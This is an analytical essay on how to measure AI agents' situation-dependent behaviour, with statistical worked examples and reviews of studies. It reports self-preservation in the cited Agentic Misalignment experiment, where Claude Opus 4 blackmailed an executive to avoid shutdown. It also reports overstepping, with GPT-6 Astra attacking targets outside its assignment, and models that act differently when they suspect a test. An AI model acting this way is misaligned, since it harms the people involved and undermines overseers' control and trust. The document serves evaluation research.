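*EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) compares models directly. Two models answer the same question, and a third judges which answer better fits a written set of values, such as universal kindness. The answering models aren't shown these values. The method combines many judgments into one score per model, and gives more weight to judges that score well themselves.

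Chang and his colleagues gave each of five models five prompts: neutral, utilitarian, Taoist, empathetic and corporate. They attribute 79% of the variance in kindness to the persona in the prompt and 21% to the model, and conclude that models have dispositions that persist across prompts. The 21% is reasonable evidence of a trait, although five models is a small sample. The model's share would probably have been larger with milder personas.

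The 79% is harder to interpret. Write $T$ for the score and $m$ for the model. The calculation splits the variance into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(T) = \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathrm{E}[T \mid m]\big) + \mathrm{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(T \mid m)\big]$$

The first part is the spread between the models' averages. The second is how much each model's score changes from persona to persona. This second part is the same size whether the personas affect all models alike or each model differently. These invented scores show the problem.

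| | Neutral prompt | Empathetic prompt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First case, model A | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| First case, model B | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Second case, model A | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| Second case, model B | 6 | 2 | 4 |

In both cases, the formula attributes 80% of the variance to the persona and 20% to the model. In the first, the empathetic prompt makes both models kinder by 4 points, so there is no interaction between persona and model. In the second, it makes model A kinder and model B less kind, and the whole 80% is interaction. The published split could therefore occur whether the models have strong signatures or none.

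In a smaller experiment from the same study, which bears more directly on signatures, Chang and colleagues scored five models for kindness on three sets of scenarios: questions from a Reddit forum, dilemmas about AI risk, and people's opening messages to a chatbot. The table shows how many points each model scored above or below the five models' average for each set.

| Model | Reddit questions | AI dilemmas | Chatbot messages |
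|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +75 | +48 | +80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +38 | +43 | −28 |
| GPT-4.1 | −14 | −62 | −85 |
| Grok 4 | −24 | −2 | +71 |
| DeepSeek V3 | −73 | −27 | −40 |

Gemini was the kindest model in all three sets, as we'd expect if kindness is a trait. Grok 4 was fourth on the Reddit questions but almost level with Gemini on the chatbot messages. The models' averages account for about 71% of the variance in these scores, and particular combinations of model and scenario set account for the other 29%. Some of the 29% must be error, but we can't tell how much without a second batch of scenarios from each source. Still, kindness seems to be mostly a trait in these five models, with some room for signatures. The sets also differ more in where their questions came from than in any psychological feature, so even a reliable difference in a model's kindness between sets would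 be hard to turn into an if-then statement.

### Signature or instability

Other researchers see this variation as a defect. *Persistent Instability in LLM’s Personality Measurements*, a paper by Tosato, Helbling and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence in 2026, tested more than 20 open models on two personality questionnaires, using 250 question orders and 100 wordings. Even in models with over 400 billion parameters, answers to the same question had a standard deviation of more than 0.3 on a five-point scale. Larger models were more consistent than smaller ones, but written reasoning generally made answers vary more. Questions adapted to language models produced about as much variation as the originals.

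Tosato and his colleagues conclude that current models may lack the foundations for consistent behavior. Their results are a good reason to distrust any single measurement, but they aren't evidence against signatures. Reordering the questions doesn't create a new kind of situation, so a signature gives no reason to expect different answers. If the effects of order are haphazard, they also mostly cancel out when averaged. With a standard deviation of 0.3, the average over 250 random orders has a standard error of only about 0.02.

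The order of the questions matters because the model can see its earlier answers. When Tosato and colleagues removed the conversation history, shuffling the questions no longer changed the answers. An agent on a long task has a much longer history, which differs in every run, so this sort of variation may be larger in agents' behavior than in questionnaire answers.

Researchers can thus interpret the same observation as either instability or adaptation. Deciding which it is requires a second sample of behavior, to check whether the pattern recurs. Tosato and colleagues measured how much the answers varied but didn't test for a recurring pattern.

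Jeong (2026), in *MTI*, takes a third view and treats changeability as an attribute in its own right. The Model Temperament Index (MTI) includes a score for reactivity, which is how much a model's output changes when the surroundings change but the task does not. Changes in surroundings include rewording a question, moving it from a hospital to a boardroom, presenting a choice as a gain or a loss, and mentioning an observer. Fleeson similarly found that some people's behavior varies more than others'.

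A reactivity score is still a trait score, because it measures the size of the changes and not their direction. Suppose one model asks for permission in 20% of cases when alone and 60% when somebody is watching, and another does the reverse. Both change by 40 percentage points and would get the same reactivity score, but their signatures are opposite.

Other parts of the index come closer to a test for signatures. Jeong profiled ten small models and put each through five rounds of growing pressure to change its opinion, from polite disagreement to an attack on its competence. Some models never gave in and others always did. Among the nine models trained to follow instructions, performance under cognitive stress and performance under adversarial stress correlated at −0.48. If toughness were a general trait, the correlation should have been positive, so different models may be sensitive to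 different kinds of stress. But with only nine models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.87 to 0.27, so a weak general trait is still possible.

The following table compares the studies by the two requirements.

| Study | Models compared | Do models respond differently to different situations? | Does the pattern recur with new examples? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kriegmair and Wulff | 10 | Yes, but to words | Partly |
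| Chang and colleagues | 5 | Probably, to different sets of scenarios | Not tested |
| Yu and colleagues | 4 | Apparently, in questionnaires | Not tested |
| Jeong | 10 | Possibly, to different kinds of stress | Not tested |
| Tosato and colleagues | Over 20 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Han, Kwon and Gratch | None | Shows only that context matters | Not tested |
| Nagao and colleagues | None | Shows only that context matters | Not tested |

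None of the seven studies here shows that models have signatures in the sense that the camp children did. They suggest that models respond differently to different material, which makes signatures plausible, but the only one with good evidence that the differences are systematic measured ratings of words. None examined the kinds of actions that an agent's owner has most reason to worry about.

### Whether the model thinks it is in a test

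Evaluators have studied such acts in simulations, where the most important feature of the situation may be whether the model thinks it is real. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) describes an experiment in which Claude Opus 4 managed email at a fictional company and learned from the messages that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut it down. In one version, the model was instructed to consider whether it was in a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those where it said it was being tested.

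The model was much more likely to use blackmail when it thought the situation was real, which looks like a clear if-then pattern. However, the experimenters did not control which runs the model took for real, so something else in its reasoning may have led it both to call the situation real and to threaten the executive. A better test of cause and effect would be to vary how realistic the messages look and check whether the rate of blackmail changes.

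Even if the belief causes the behavior, a comparison involving one model and one story can't establish a signature. Other models might respond to realism in the same way, and the pattern would then be normal for models rather than part of Claude's signature. A replication would need several models and several unrelated stories.

The rerun of Asch's conformity experiment includes the comparison between models that is missing here. Announcing the experiment made gpt-oss-120B conform but hardly affected the two Llama models, and part of the effect remained after the switch to invented symbols. This is some of the better evidence for a signature in a model, though it covers only one behavior and two versions of the prompt. Recognizing a test also seems to have had opposite effects in the two experiments, as it was associated with better behavior in Claude and worse answers in gpt-oss-120B. Evaluators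 therefore can't assume that a model will always behave better when it recognizes a test.

Suspicion of being tested can also make two models look different when they would act alike under the same belief about whether the situation is real. Suppose two models both use blackmail in 55.1% of runs they take for real and 6.5% of runs they take for tests. If the first suspects a test in 20% of runs and the second in 80%, their overall rates will be about 45% and 16%. An evaluator who saw only these overall rates would conclude that the second model was much safer, when it only suspects tests more often. In Mischel and Shoda's terms, the models differ in how they interpret the situation, not in how they act on that interpretation.

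### Two models in one kind of situation

The UK AI Security Institute compared two OpenAI models in a simulated cyber test, as The Next Web reported in September 2026. GPT-6 Astra, tested before its release with some safeguards switched off, attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs without being asked to. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%. The difference matters for deciding how closely to supervise Astra, but it could come from a trait or from a signature.

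In the next table, only the first row contains the institute's figures. The others are invented.

| Conduct | Sol | Astra, if it has a trait | Astra, if it has a signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks targets outside its assignment | 6.3% | 29.2% | 29.2% |
| Reads files it has no permission to read | 10% | 41% | 8% |
| Deletes data without asking | 5% | 24% | 6% |

If Astra has a general tendency to overstep its instructions, it should do so more than Sol in every row. In the trait column, the odds that Astra oversteps (the chance that it does, divided by the chance that it doesn't) are about six times Sol's throughout. If Astra has a signature, it may overstep unusually often in cyber tests and be ordinary elsewhere. Both columns start with the same 29.2%, so more runs of the same test would make the first row's figures more precise but couldn't distinguish a trait from a signature.

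If Astra's overstepping is a trait, a company that uses it for bookkeeping should expect it to overstep there too. If the overstepping is an if-then signature, the company could concentrate its supervision on work that involves computer security.

The figures count only attacks that the models completed, so a third possibility is that Sol tried about as often as Astra but failed more. The gap would then reflect skill rather than willingness. Counting attempts as well as successes would help settle this. Separating a trait from a signature would then require testing several other kinds of opportunity to overstep, with more than one scenario for each, and enough other models to establish what is normal in each.

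## How to measure an agent's signature

To find out whether an agent has an if-then signature, a tester picks an act to count and several kinds of situation, writes scenarios of each kind, and runs every agent on every scenario several times. The tester then compares each agent's behavior with the norm for each kind of situation, and checks whether the agent's pattern also appears in scenarios not used to find it. The tester should fix the act, the kinds of situation and the scenarios before looking at any results.

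### The act

Stopping to ask is a good act to measure first, because it shows up in an agent's log and matters to the agent's owner. A definition that would work for most agents is that the agent ends its turn with a question to a person and waits for the answer before it changes a file, sends a message or spends money. The definition must include the waiting, because an agent can write "Shall I go ahead?" and go ahead in the same step.

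The harness may also request approval on the agent's behalf. According to Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, Claude Code's default settings require the user to approve each action, so a tester who counted these prompts would find every model equally careful. In the same study, 21% of the stops Claude Code itself initiated were to gather diagnostic information or test results. An agent that asks the user to run a test isn't necessarily unsure whether it may act, so the tester has to decide beforehand whether to count such requests.

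Brennan and Cheong (2026), in *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents*, recommend scoring an agent's style separately from its stance, meaning what it recommends, disputes or refuses. An agent that writes "I want to be careful here" and then deletes the files is careful only in style.

The act also has to be one on which agents differ, which ruled out the bank's identity checks. This requirement would rule out simple factual questions for the 17 characters that Brennan and Cheong made by giving one model 17 different written personas, since all of them correctly answered a question about the Great Wall of China.

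### Scenarios and runs

Suppose the tester chooses four kinds of situation from the candidate features for agents. The instructions may be unclear, as when a user asks the agent to "clear out the old reports" without saying which are old. The agent may lack permission for something the task requires. The task may be failing, with the same test returning an error for the third time. Or the request may come from an outsider, such as a stranger who emails to ask for a copy of the customer list.

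The tester needs many scenarios of each kind, with different files, tools and wording, because in a single scenario the agent might be responding to the reports or the customer list rather than to the feature being tested. It also helps to write a second version of each scenario without the feature, such as the same request with the old reports listed by name. Brennan and Cheong call for a calm version of every scenario in which a user puts the agent under pressure, because without one the tester can't measure the change.

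Anthropic has released a tool called Bloom that does much of the writing by generating a large set of scenarios from a description of one behavior. Anthropic used it to compare 16 models on four behaviors, including self-preservation, with 100 runs in each set. It reported how often each model's conduct scored at least 7 out of 10 for the behavior. This is a trait score because it is a single rate over many scenarios. To look for signatures, a tester could generate a separate set for each kind of situation and report the rates separately.

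Every agent must face the same scenarios, because measuring what is distinctive in an agent's response to a scenario means subtracting the average response of all the agents. Lakey gives the example of parents. Hardly anyone else has the same mother, so there is no average to subtract from a person's response to her. Logs from ordinary work have the same problem. If one company's agent asks more questions than another's, it may only have received vaguer requests.

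Each run should start from the same state, without memories of earlier runs, and use the sampling settings the agent uses in real work. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, points out that turning off random sampling doesn't remove a model's uncertainty. With random sampling off, a model that is almost evenly split between asking and acting will do the same thing nearly every time, so sixteen runs will reveal little more than one.

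### Two agents with the same average

All the figures in this example are invented. A tester puts a group of agents through the four kinds of situation. The group includes two new agents, again called A and B. In each kind of situation, the agents stop to ask in 0.50 of runs on average, with a standard deviation of 0.20 between agents. The table gives the rates for A and B, with standardized scores in brackets. The last column comes from a second set of scenarios, which had the same group averages and standard deviations.

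| Kind of situation | Agent A | Agent B | Agent A, second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear instruction | 0.80 (1.5) | 0.20 (−1.5) | 0.75 (1.25) |
| Missing permission | 0.60 (0.5) | 0.40 (−0.5) | 0.65 (0.75) |
| Failing task | 0.20 (−1.5) | 0.80 (1.5) | 0.25 (−1.25) |
| Request from an outsider | 0.40 (−0.5) | 0.60 (0.5) | 0.35 (−0.75) |
| Average | 0.50 (0) | 0.50 (0) | 0.50 (0) |

The scores come from the same calculation that Mischel and Shoda used for the camp children. A's score under unclear instructions is $(0.80 - 0.50)/0.20 = 1.5$. Both agents have a trait score equal to the group average, but their profiles are opposite. A asks when it doesn't know what the user wants and presses on when a task is failing, while B guesses what the user wants and asks for help when a task is failing.

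A's profile stability is the correlation between its two sets of scores. Since both sets average zero, the tester can multiply the scores in pairs, add up the products, and divide by the square root of the two sums of squares multiplied together:

$$\frac{1.875 + 0.375 + 1.875 + 0.375}{\sqrt{5 \times 4.25}} = \frac{4.5}{4.61} = 0.98$$

This is high, but chance alone would produce 0.98 or more about one time in eighty, because with four unrelated pairs of normally distributed scores, every correlation between −1 and 1 is equally likely. As at the camp, the average over the whole group is better evidence than any one profile. More kinds of situation would also help, since chance correlations are typically about 0.58 in size with four kinds and 0.38 with eight.

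The tester can also split one set of scenarios in half instead of writing a second set. All the runs of one scenario must go into the same half, for the reason the odd-number programs illustrated. Any one split may give an unrepresentative result by chance, so the tester should average over several, as Zhao and colleagues did with ten random splits of their agents' runs.

### Where the variation comes from

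A correlation for each agent is easy to understand but doesn't tell the tester why a profile is unstable. For that, it helps to divide up the variation in all the runs at once. Let $Y_{aksr}$ be 1 if agent $a$ stops to ask in run $r$ of scenario $s$, which is of kind $k$, and 0 if it doesn't. Then

$$Y_{aksr} = \mu + A_a + K_k + (AK)_{ak} + S_{ks} + (AS)_{aks} + e_{aksr}$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average. The next table explains the other terms.

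| Term | Source | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| $A_a$ | Agent | A asks more than other agents in every kind of situation |
| $K_k$ | Kind | All agents ask more when they lack permission |
| $(AK)_{ak}$ | Agent by kind | A asks unusually often when instructions are unclear |
| $S_{ks}$ | Scenario | All agents ask about one especially confusing request |
| $(AS)_{aks}$ | Agent by scenario | A asks unusually often about one request that mentions payroll |
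| $e_{aksr}$ | Residual | A asks in one run and not in the next, with nothing changed |

Only the agent-by-kind term is a signature. The agent term is a trait, because it is the same in every kind of situation. The kind and scenario terms are the same for all agents, so they don't distinguish one agent from another. The agent-by-scenario term does, and it may be perfectly repeatable, but it doesn't carry over to other situations of the same kind. The residual doesn't recur when the tester repeats the same scenario.

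Research that doesn't separate all of these terms is hard to interpret. For example, the study of Reddit posts described in *Personas Are Not People* did not remove measurement noise from its figure for the variation within users. Every term in the model except the agent term can contribute to a figure like that.

Lakey gives a simulated example of how grouping situations into kinds can hide a pattern. One person scores 2 and 4 in two situations that concern relationships, and 4 and 2 in two that concern achievement. Both kinds average 3, so the person seems to respond to them identically, although the responses within each kind differ a good deal. Among agents, this would appear as large agent-by-scenario variance and small agent-by-kind variance. The agents could be reacting to arbitrary details, or the tester could have sorted the scenarios by the wrong feature. Lakey advises measuring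 individual situations first and looking for a simpler classification afterwards. The tester then has to try that classification on new scenarios, because it was made to fit the old ones.

Standard statistical software can estimate the variance of each term. The estimated agent-by-kind variance will often be slightly above zero even when the true variance is zero, so the tester should run the same analysis on data simulated without an interaction, as Kriegmair and Wulff did for their word ratings.

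### How many scenarios and how many runs

The variances also show how reliable a profile will be before anyone pays for the full test. Write $V_{ak}$ for the agent-by-kind variance, $V_{as}$ for agent-by-scenario and $V_e$ for the residual. An agent's average over $n$ scenarios of one kind, with $r$ runs of each, contains the whole of its signature. The quirks of individual scenarios partly cancel out, and so do the accidents of individual runs. The reliability of the profile is therefore

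$$R = \frac{V_{ak}}{V_{ak} + V_{as}/n + V_e/(nr)}$$

Adding scenarios reduces both sources of error, but adding runs of the same scenarios reduces only the residual error. Suppose the variances are 0.02 for agent by kind, 0.03 for agent by scenario and 0.20 for the residual. (These add up to 0.25, the maximum variance of a yes-or-no act, so this example assumes that agents, kinds and scenarios don't differ in their averages.) Each row of the table uses 80 runs per agent in each kind of situation.

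| Scenarios per kind | Runs of each | Profile reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 16 | 0.70 |
| 20 | 4 | 0.83 |
| 80 | 1 | 0.87 |

With five scenarios, even unlimited runs would raise the reliability only to 0.77. Eighty scenarios run once each are slightly better than twenty run four times each, but somebody has to write and check them all, and with single runs the tester can't separate a scenario's quirks from chance. Using twenty scenarios for each of four kinds of situation, with four runs per scenario, takes 320 runs per agent. If the tester splits each set of twenty scenarios in half, the two resulting profiles should correlate at about 0.71, which the Spearman–Brown formula converts to a reliability of 0.83 for the full set.

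The real variances will differ from these, so a small pilot test is worthwhile. Messing recommends running one to decide how many test items, prompt wordings, graders and reruns to use.

Many published tests have too few scenarios to measure a signature reliably. Brennan and Cheong want agents to show a stable behavioral signature across six settings, such as emotional support and ethical judgment, but they use only 15 prompts, an average of two and a half per setting. Given the variances above, no number of reruns would raise the reliability of such a profile much beyond 0.6.

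A general trait of caution could also explain Brennan and Cheong's preliminary evidence of a signature. Two characters gave advice about a friend's weak novel and about a coworker who takes credit for the user's work. On both prompts, the skeptical character added precautions that the earnest one left out, such as documenting evidence before going to a manager. Brennan and Cheong describe these additions as if-then signatures, but the conditions are in the advice. The character's own behavior was equally cautious on both prompts.

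Counting only reruns also makes results look more precise than they are. In the row with five scenarios, each rate has a standard error of 5 percentage points from reruns alone, and about 9 when the choice of scenarios is included. Messing found the same problem in Terminal-Bench 2.0, whose leaderboard calculates its margins of error from repeated runs of the same 89 tasks. Four of the 16 pairs of neighboring models were clearly different by those margins, but none were once Messing allowed for the choice of tasks and harness.

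*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes statistical models for such evaluations. It distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider set of questions they represent. A claim about an agent's signature also covers situations beyond those tested, so it needs the larger margin of error that applies to the wider set.

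### Signature against trait score

A reliable signature is useful only if it predicts an agent's behavior in unseen scenarios better than the agent's trait score does. In a similar test with people that Lakey reviews, students watched short videos of several instructors at the start of a semester and rated how well each one taught. Their ratings predicted which instructors each student would later find unusually effective in full lectures, even after accounting for how generously the student rated and how good the instructor was in general.

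The tester makes two forecasts of an agent's behavior in each kind of situation. The trait forecast is the normal rate for that kind of situation plus the agent's average difference from the group. The signature forecast is the trait forecast plus the agent's own deviation in that kind of situation, multiplied by the profile reliability $R$, as in the forecast for the invented boy with the quick temper.

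Agent A's average equals the group's, so its trait forecast is 0.50 for every kind. With a reliability of 0.70, its signature forecast under unclear instructions is $0.50 + 0.70 \times 0.30 = 0.71$. The next table compares both forecasts with A's rates in the second set of scenarios. The figures are again invented.

| Kind of situation | Trait forecast | Signature forecast | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
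| Unclear instruction | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Missing permission | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Failing task | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Request from an outsider | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.35 |

The trait forecast is off by 20 percentage points on average, and the signature forecast by 6. A real test would compare the errors across all the agents, because the signature forecast could be more accurate for one agent by luck.

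The adjustment for reliability matters a great deal. Apart from errors that affect all forecasts equally, the average squared errors are

$$\text{trait: } V_{ak} \qquad \text{unadjusted signature: } \frac{V_{as}}{n} + \frac{V_e}{nr} \qquad \text{adjusted signature: } (1 - R)\,V_{ak}$$

The unadjusted signature is therefore better than the trait score only if the reliability is above 0.5. With one scenario of each kind and 80 runs, its squared error would be 0.0325, compared with 0.02 for the trait score, so the tester would do better to ignore the profile. The camp children's profiles of verbal aggression, with a stability of 0.47 between samples, would have fallen just short of 0.5. The adjusted signature is never worse on average if the tester has estimated the reliability well, but it hardly differs from the trait forecast when the reliability is low.

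The signature predicts a rate, but individual runs remain hard to predict. Given the variances in the table of scenarios and runs, even knowing an agent's profile perfectly would explain only 8% of the variation between runs (0.02 out of 0.25).

The forecasts so far cover new scenarios of kinds that the tester has already used. For a new kind, Lakey suggests working out how much weight each person gives to particular features and applying those weights to a description of the new situation, much as the music service Pandora recommends songs. If an agent's rate of asking rises by 30 points when an act can't be undone and by 10 when an outsider makes the request, the tester could forecast a rise of 40 when an outsider requests something irreversible. This assumes that the effects add up and that the agent sees the request as irreversible. Lakey expects similar trouble with people, because observers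 often describe a situation differently from how the person sees it.

### Automated graders

Programs can check whether an agent waited for an answer, but they can't easily tell whether it asked a real question. Testers often leave such judgments to another language model, and the choice of grader can affect the results more than anything else. Messing had three graders score 141 replies from four models on AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons. Differences in the graders' strictness accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the overall result, and their disagreements over particular replies accounted for another 16.7%. The wording of the grading instructions accounted for less than 0.5%.

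A strict grader distorts a profile less than it distorts an absolute rate. If the grader undercounts every agent's questions, the group's average falls too, so much of the error cancels when the tester compares each agent with the group.

Grading errors that depend on both the agent and the kind of situation don't cancel out. Suppose agent A tends to write "Shall I try again?" when a task is failing, then tries again without waiting for an answer. A grader that counts this as asking will give A a false peak in asking during failing tasks. The peak will recur in new scenarios and pass the test of prediction, because the grader makes the same mistake each time. Messing acknowledges that his method doesn't capture interactions between the tested model and the grader.

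The best protection against grader mistakes is to have people label a sample of runs from every agent in every kind of situation, so that the tester can see whether the mistakes are concentrated in particular agents or situations. Using several graders also helps. In Messing's projections, three graders and three wordings cut the standard error of the safety result by 49% compared with one of each, at nine times the cost. Adding two more wordings and eight repetitions reduced it by only about another 5%, at 120 times the original cost. The Bloom comparison of 16 models used Claude Opus 4.1 as its only evaluator, so readers can't tell from it how much the results depend on that choice.

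### Rare acts

Deleting a customer's only backup is more serious than failing to ask a question, but much rarer. If an agent does it in 2% of runs, a tester has about a 20% chance of never seeing it in 80 runs. Reliably telling a 2% rate from a 4% rate takes around 1,100 runs per agent. Standardizing makes the problem worse if hardly any agent does it. When the standard deviation between agents is one percentage point, a single deletion in 80 runs raises an agent's standardized score by 1.25.

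Ordinary work provides few chances to observe such acts. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million tool calls, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. Testers can write scenarios that make the act more tempting, or count a more common act that tends to come before it, such as opening a file without permission. Both methods give them more to count, but don't measure how often the agent would delete a backup in normal use. Messing notes that 94% of the items on AILuminate were clearly safe, and that the variation came from the remaining 6%, where graders disagreed. Concentrating on borderline cases is therefore efficient, as long as nobody reads the results as an overall failure rate.

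Percentages can also make a trait look like a signature. Suppose an agent's odds of overstepping are three times the normal odds in every kind of situation. Where the normal rate is 50%, the agent's will be 75%, which is 25 points higher. Where the normal rate is 2%, the agent's will be 5.8%, less than 4 points higher. An analysis of percentages will show a large agent-by-kind effect, even though one number describes the agent completely. An analysis of log-odds, which the generalized linear models in Keller and colleagues' report make possible, won't show that effect. The trait forecast should use log-odds too, or the comparison will unfairly favor the signature forecast.

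### Few agents to compare

Agents A and B had mirror-image signatures because of how they behaved. If they had been the only two agents in the test, their signatures would have mirrored each other however they behaved, because the average of two numbers is always halfway between them. An ordinary agent tested with only one odd agent would therefore look just as unusual as the odd one.

Larger groups reduce this problem slowly. If ten agents have a standard deviation of 0.20 on some kind of situation, the true standard deviation for agents of that sort could plausibly be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.37, so a standardized score of 1.5 might really be anywhere from 0.8 to 2.1. With few agents, it's safer to report differences in percentage points and to compare each agent with the average of the other agents.

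### Agents that recognize tests

An agent that behaves differently when it suspects a test is a problem for every method of measurement, but it can also produce a false signature if some scenarios arouse more suspicion than others. Suppose an agent stops to ask in 90% of runs when it suspects a test and 40% when it doesn't. The tester's emails from outsiders are clumsily written, so the agent suspects a test in 80% of those runs but only 20% of the others. It will then stop to ask in 80% of runs with an outsider and 50% of the rest. In real work, where it suspects nothing, it would ask 40% of the time whether or not an outsider was involved.

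The false peak would be stable, and testing on unseen scenarios by the same writer wouldn't expose it, because these would be clumsy in the same way. It is better to take some of the unseen scenarios from another source, such as records of real tasks with the private details replaced. The tester can also have people or other models rate how artificial each scenario looks, then rewrite the scenarios until each kind is about equally convincing. The strongest check is to compare the forecasts with logs of the agent's actual use, although the tester can't control which situations arise there.

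### When a trait score is enough

A signature is worth measuring only if the result could affect a decision. If a company will give its agent the four kinds of situation in equal numbers, A and B will stop to ask equally often over the year, so the company doesn't need their profiles unless questions are more valuable in one kind of situation than another. A developer who wants to know whether a new version asks too many questions overall can start with the average.

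A trait score is also the better choice when there are few runs. Suppose agents' averages vary as much as their profiles do, with a variance of 0.02 each, and the invented residual variance is set to 0.18 to make room for this. With only 20 runs per agent, each on a different scenario and five in each kind, a tester would measure the averages over these four kinds with a reliability of about 0.66 and the profiles with a reliability of only 0.32. The adjusted signature forecast would then remove about a third of the squared error that the agent-by-kind variance adds to the trait forecast. If a larger test showed that the agent-by-kind variance was close to zero, there would be almost no such error to remove, and a single trait score would describe an agent just as well as a profile of four numbers.

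## Telling a changed agent from a changed mix of situations

If an agent asks permission less often in the last hour of a long task than in the first, it may have become less careful, or it may have cleared up everything vague about the request early on and have little left to ask about. An owner has to tell these apart to know whether last month's measurements still hold.

A change in records of ordinary use can come from the agent or from its mix of situations. The 99.9th percentile of the time Claude Code works without stopping rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. Anthropic says that the product, the tasks and the users were all changing at once, and that it could measure only the net result. The figure later fell somewhat. Anthropic's possible explanations are that the number of users had doubled and that users may have gone back from hobby projects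 to more narrowly defined work after the holidays.

### Drift as a changed response

Drift here means a change in how an agent responds to a given kind of situation. An agent that used to ask for clarification on 80% of unclear instructions and now does so on 50% has drifted. If it still asks on 80% but receives fewer unclear instructions, it will ask less often overall without having drifted. Drift can be an improvement, such as when an agent that used to delete files without asking starts to ask first. Researchers often use the word more loosely, for almost any change over time in how an agent acts or describes itself.

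To separate drift from a change in the mix, write $p_k$ for the share of an agent's situations that are of kind $k$, and $b_k$ for its response, the rate at which it asks in that kind of situation. Its average rate of asking is

$$B = \sum_k p_k b_k$$

Between an earlier and a later period, the average changes by

$$\Delta B = \sum_k \Delta p_k\,\bar b_k + \sum_k \bar p_k\,\Delta b_k$$

where $\Delta$ is the later value minus the earlier one, and a bar marks the mean of the two. The first sum is the effect of the changed mix, and the second is the effect of drift. Demographers have used the same calculation since the 1950s to check whether a country's death rate rose because people became less healthy or because the population grew older.

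Take agent A again, with the response rates it had when the tester measured its signature. All the figures are invented.

| Kind of situation | Share, earlier | Share, later | A asks, earlier | A asks, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear instruction | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Missing permission | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Failing task | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Request from an outsider | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

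A's average starts at 0.60 ($0.4 \times 0.80 + 0.3 \times 0.60 + 0.1 \times 0.20 + 0.2 \times 0.40$), and its later value depends on which columns change.

| What changes | New average | Effect of the mix | Effect of drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the shares | 0.40 | −0.20 | 0 |
| Only A's responses | 0.40 | 0 | −0.20 |
| Both | 0.30 | −0.15 | −0.15 |

The first two rows have the same average, so an owner who tracks only the average can't tell them apart. In the first row, A behaves as before in every kind of situation, so nothing needs repair. In the second, A has become more willing to guess what an unclear instruction means and to go ahead without permission.

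In the third row, the mean responses are 0.65, 0.50, 0.20 and 0.35, so the effect of the mix is $-0.3 \times 0.65 - 0.1 \times 0.50 + 0.3 \times 0.20 + 0.1 \times 0.35 = -0.15$. The mean share of every kind is 0.25, so the effect of drift is $0.25 \times (-0.30 - 0.20 + 0 - 0.10) = -0.15$. Each change alone would lower the average by 0.20, but together they lower it by only 0.30, because A now gets few unclear instructions, the kind where its response fell most. Using means divides this overlap of 0.10 equally between the two effects. Another convention would divide the total change slightly differently.

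The average can also stay the same while an agent drifts. Suppose A started with its earlier responses and the later shares, and ended with its later responses and the earlier shares. Its average would be 0.40 both times. The effects of drift can also cancel out if an agent asks less in one kind of situation and more in another, so it is safer to report the change for each kind separately.

### Missing denominators and rare kinds

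To calculate a response rate, the tester needs to know how often the agent could have asked and didn't. Anthropic's breakdown of why Claude Code stops doesn't include this, because it only gives each reason's share of stops. Clarifying vague requests accounts for 13% of stops, and that share would fall if users wrote clearer requests, if the agent proceeded with more vague requests without asking, or if it stopped more often for other reasons.

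The situations within one kind can also change over time. For example, the unclear instructions an agent gets late in a task may be less confusing than the early ones. The agent will then ask about fewer of them, even if it would still treat any particular instruction the same way. A tester can best guard against this by giving the agent the same scenarios at both times, such as those the tester wrote to measure its signature.

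Written scenarios also help when a kind of situation is rare. If 10 of the 100 situations an agent meets in each period are failing tasks, it might ask in two of them in the first period and four in the second. The observed rate rises by 20 percentage points, but the standard error of the difference is also about 20 points. If a kind never comes up in one of the periods, it has no response rate for that period, so the formula can't be used. Merging it with a similar kind makes the calculation possible, but a changing mix within the merged kind can then be mistaken for drift.

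An agent's average behavior barely changes when the agent drifts only in rare situations. If requests to delete irreplaceable data make up 1% of its work, the agent could go from always asking about them to never asking, and its average rate of asking would fall by only one percentage point.

### Situations the agent brings about

The formula counts changes in the mix separately from changes in the agent, but an agent's own acts affect which situations it meets next. If A stops asking about unclear instructions, it will guess wrong more often and run into more failing tasks, where it seldom asks. The formula counts part of the resulting fall in asking as a change in the mix, even though the fall began with drift. It adds up the changes correctly but does not identify their causes.

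*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026), for example, put models in charge of a simulated trading fund and told them to maximize profit while messages urged them to favor the environment. Every model tested except the older GPT-4o-mini kept to the profit goal almost perfectly for 30 steps. But when the other models took over a fund that GPT-4o-mini had already steered away from that goal, several continued in the same direction. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal.

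The score in this experiment depends on what the fund holds, not only on what the model buys:

$$GD = 0.5 - 0.5 \times \frac{\text{right stocks} - \text{wrong stocks}}{\text{total}}$$

A model that inherits $80 million in the wrong stocks and $20 million in the right ones starts with a score of 0.8, where 0 is perfect. If it then invests another $100 million, all in the right stocks, its score is still 0.4. Many models in a related experiment did roughly this, investing new money correctly but failing to sell the old holdings. Menon and colleagues reasonably count this as drift, because the instructions covered the whole budget. For this analysis, however, one would treat new money and inherited holdings as two kinds of situation and calculate a response for each. All the models in the main takeover experiment also inherited the same run, so the results may reflect something peculiar to that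 run.

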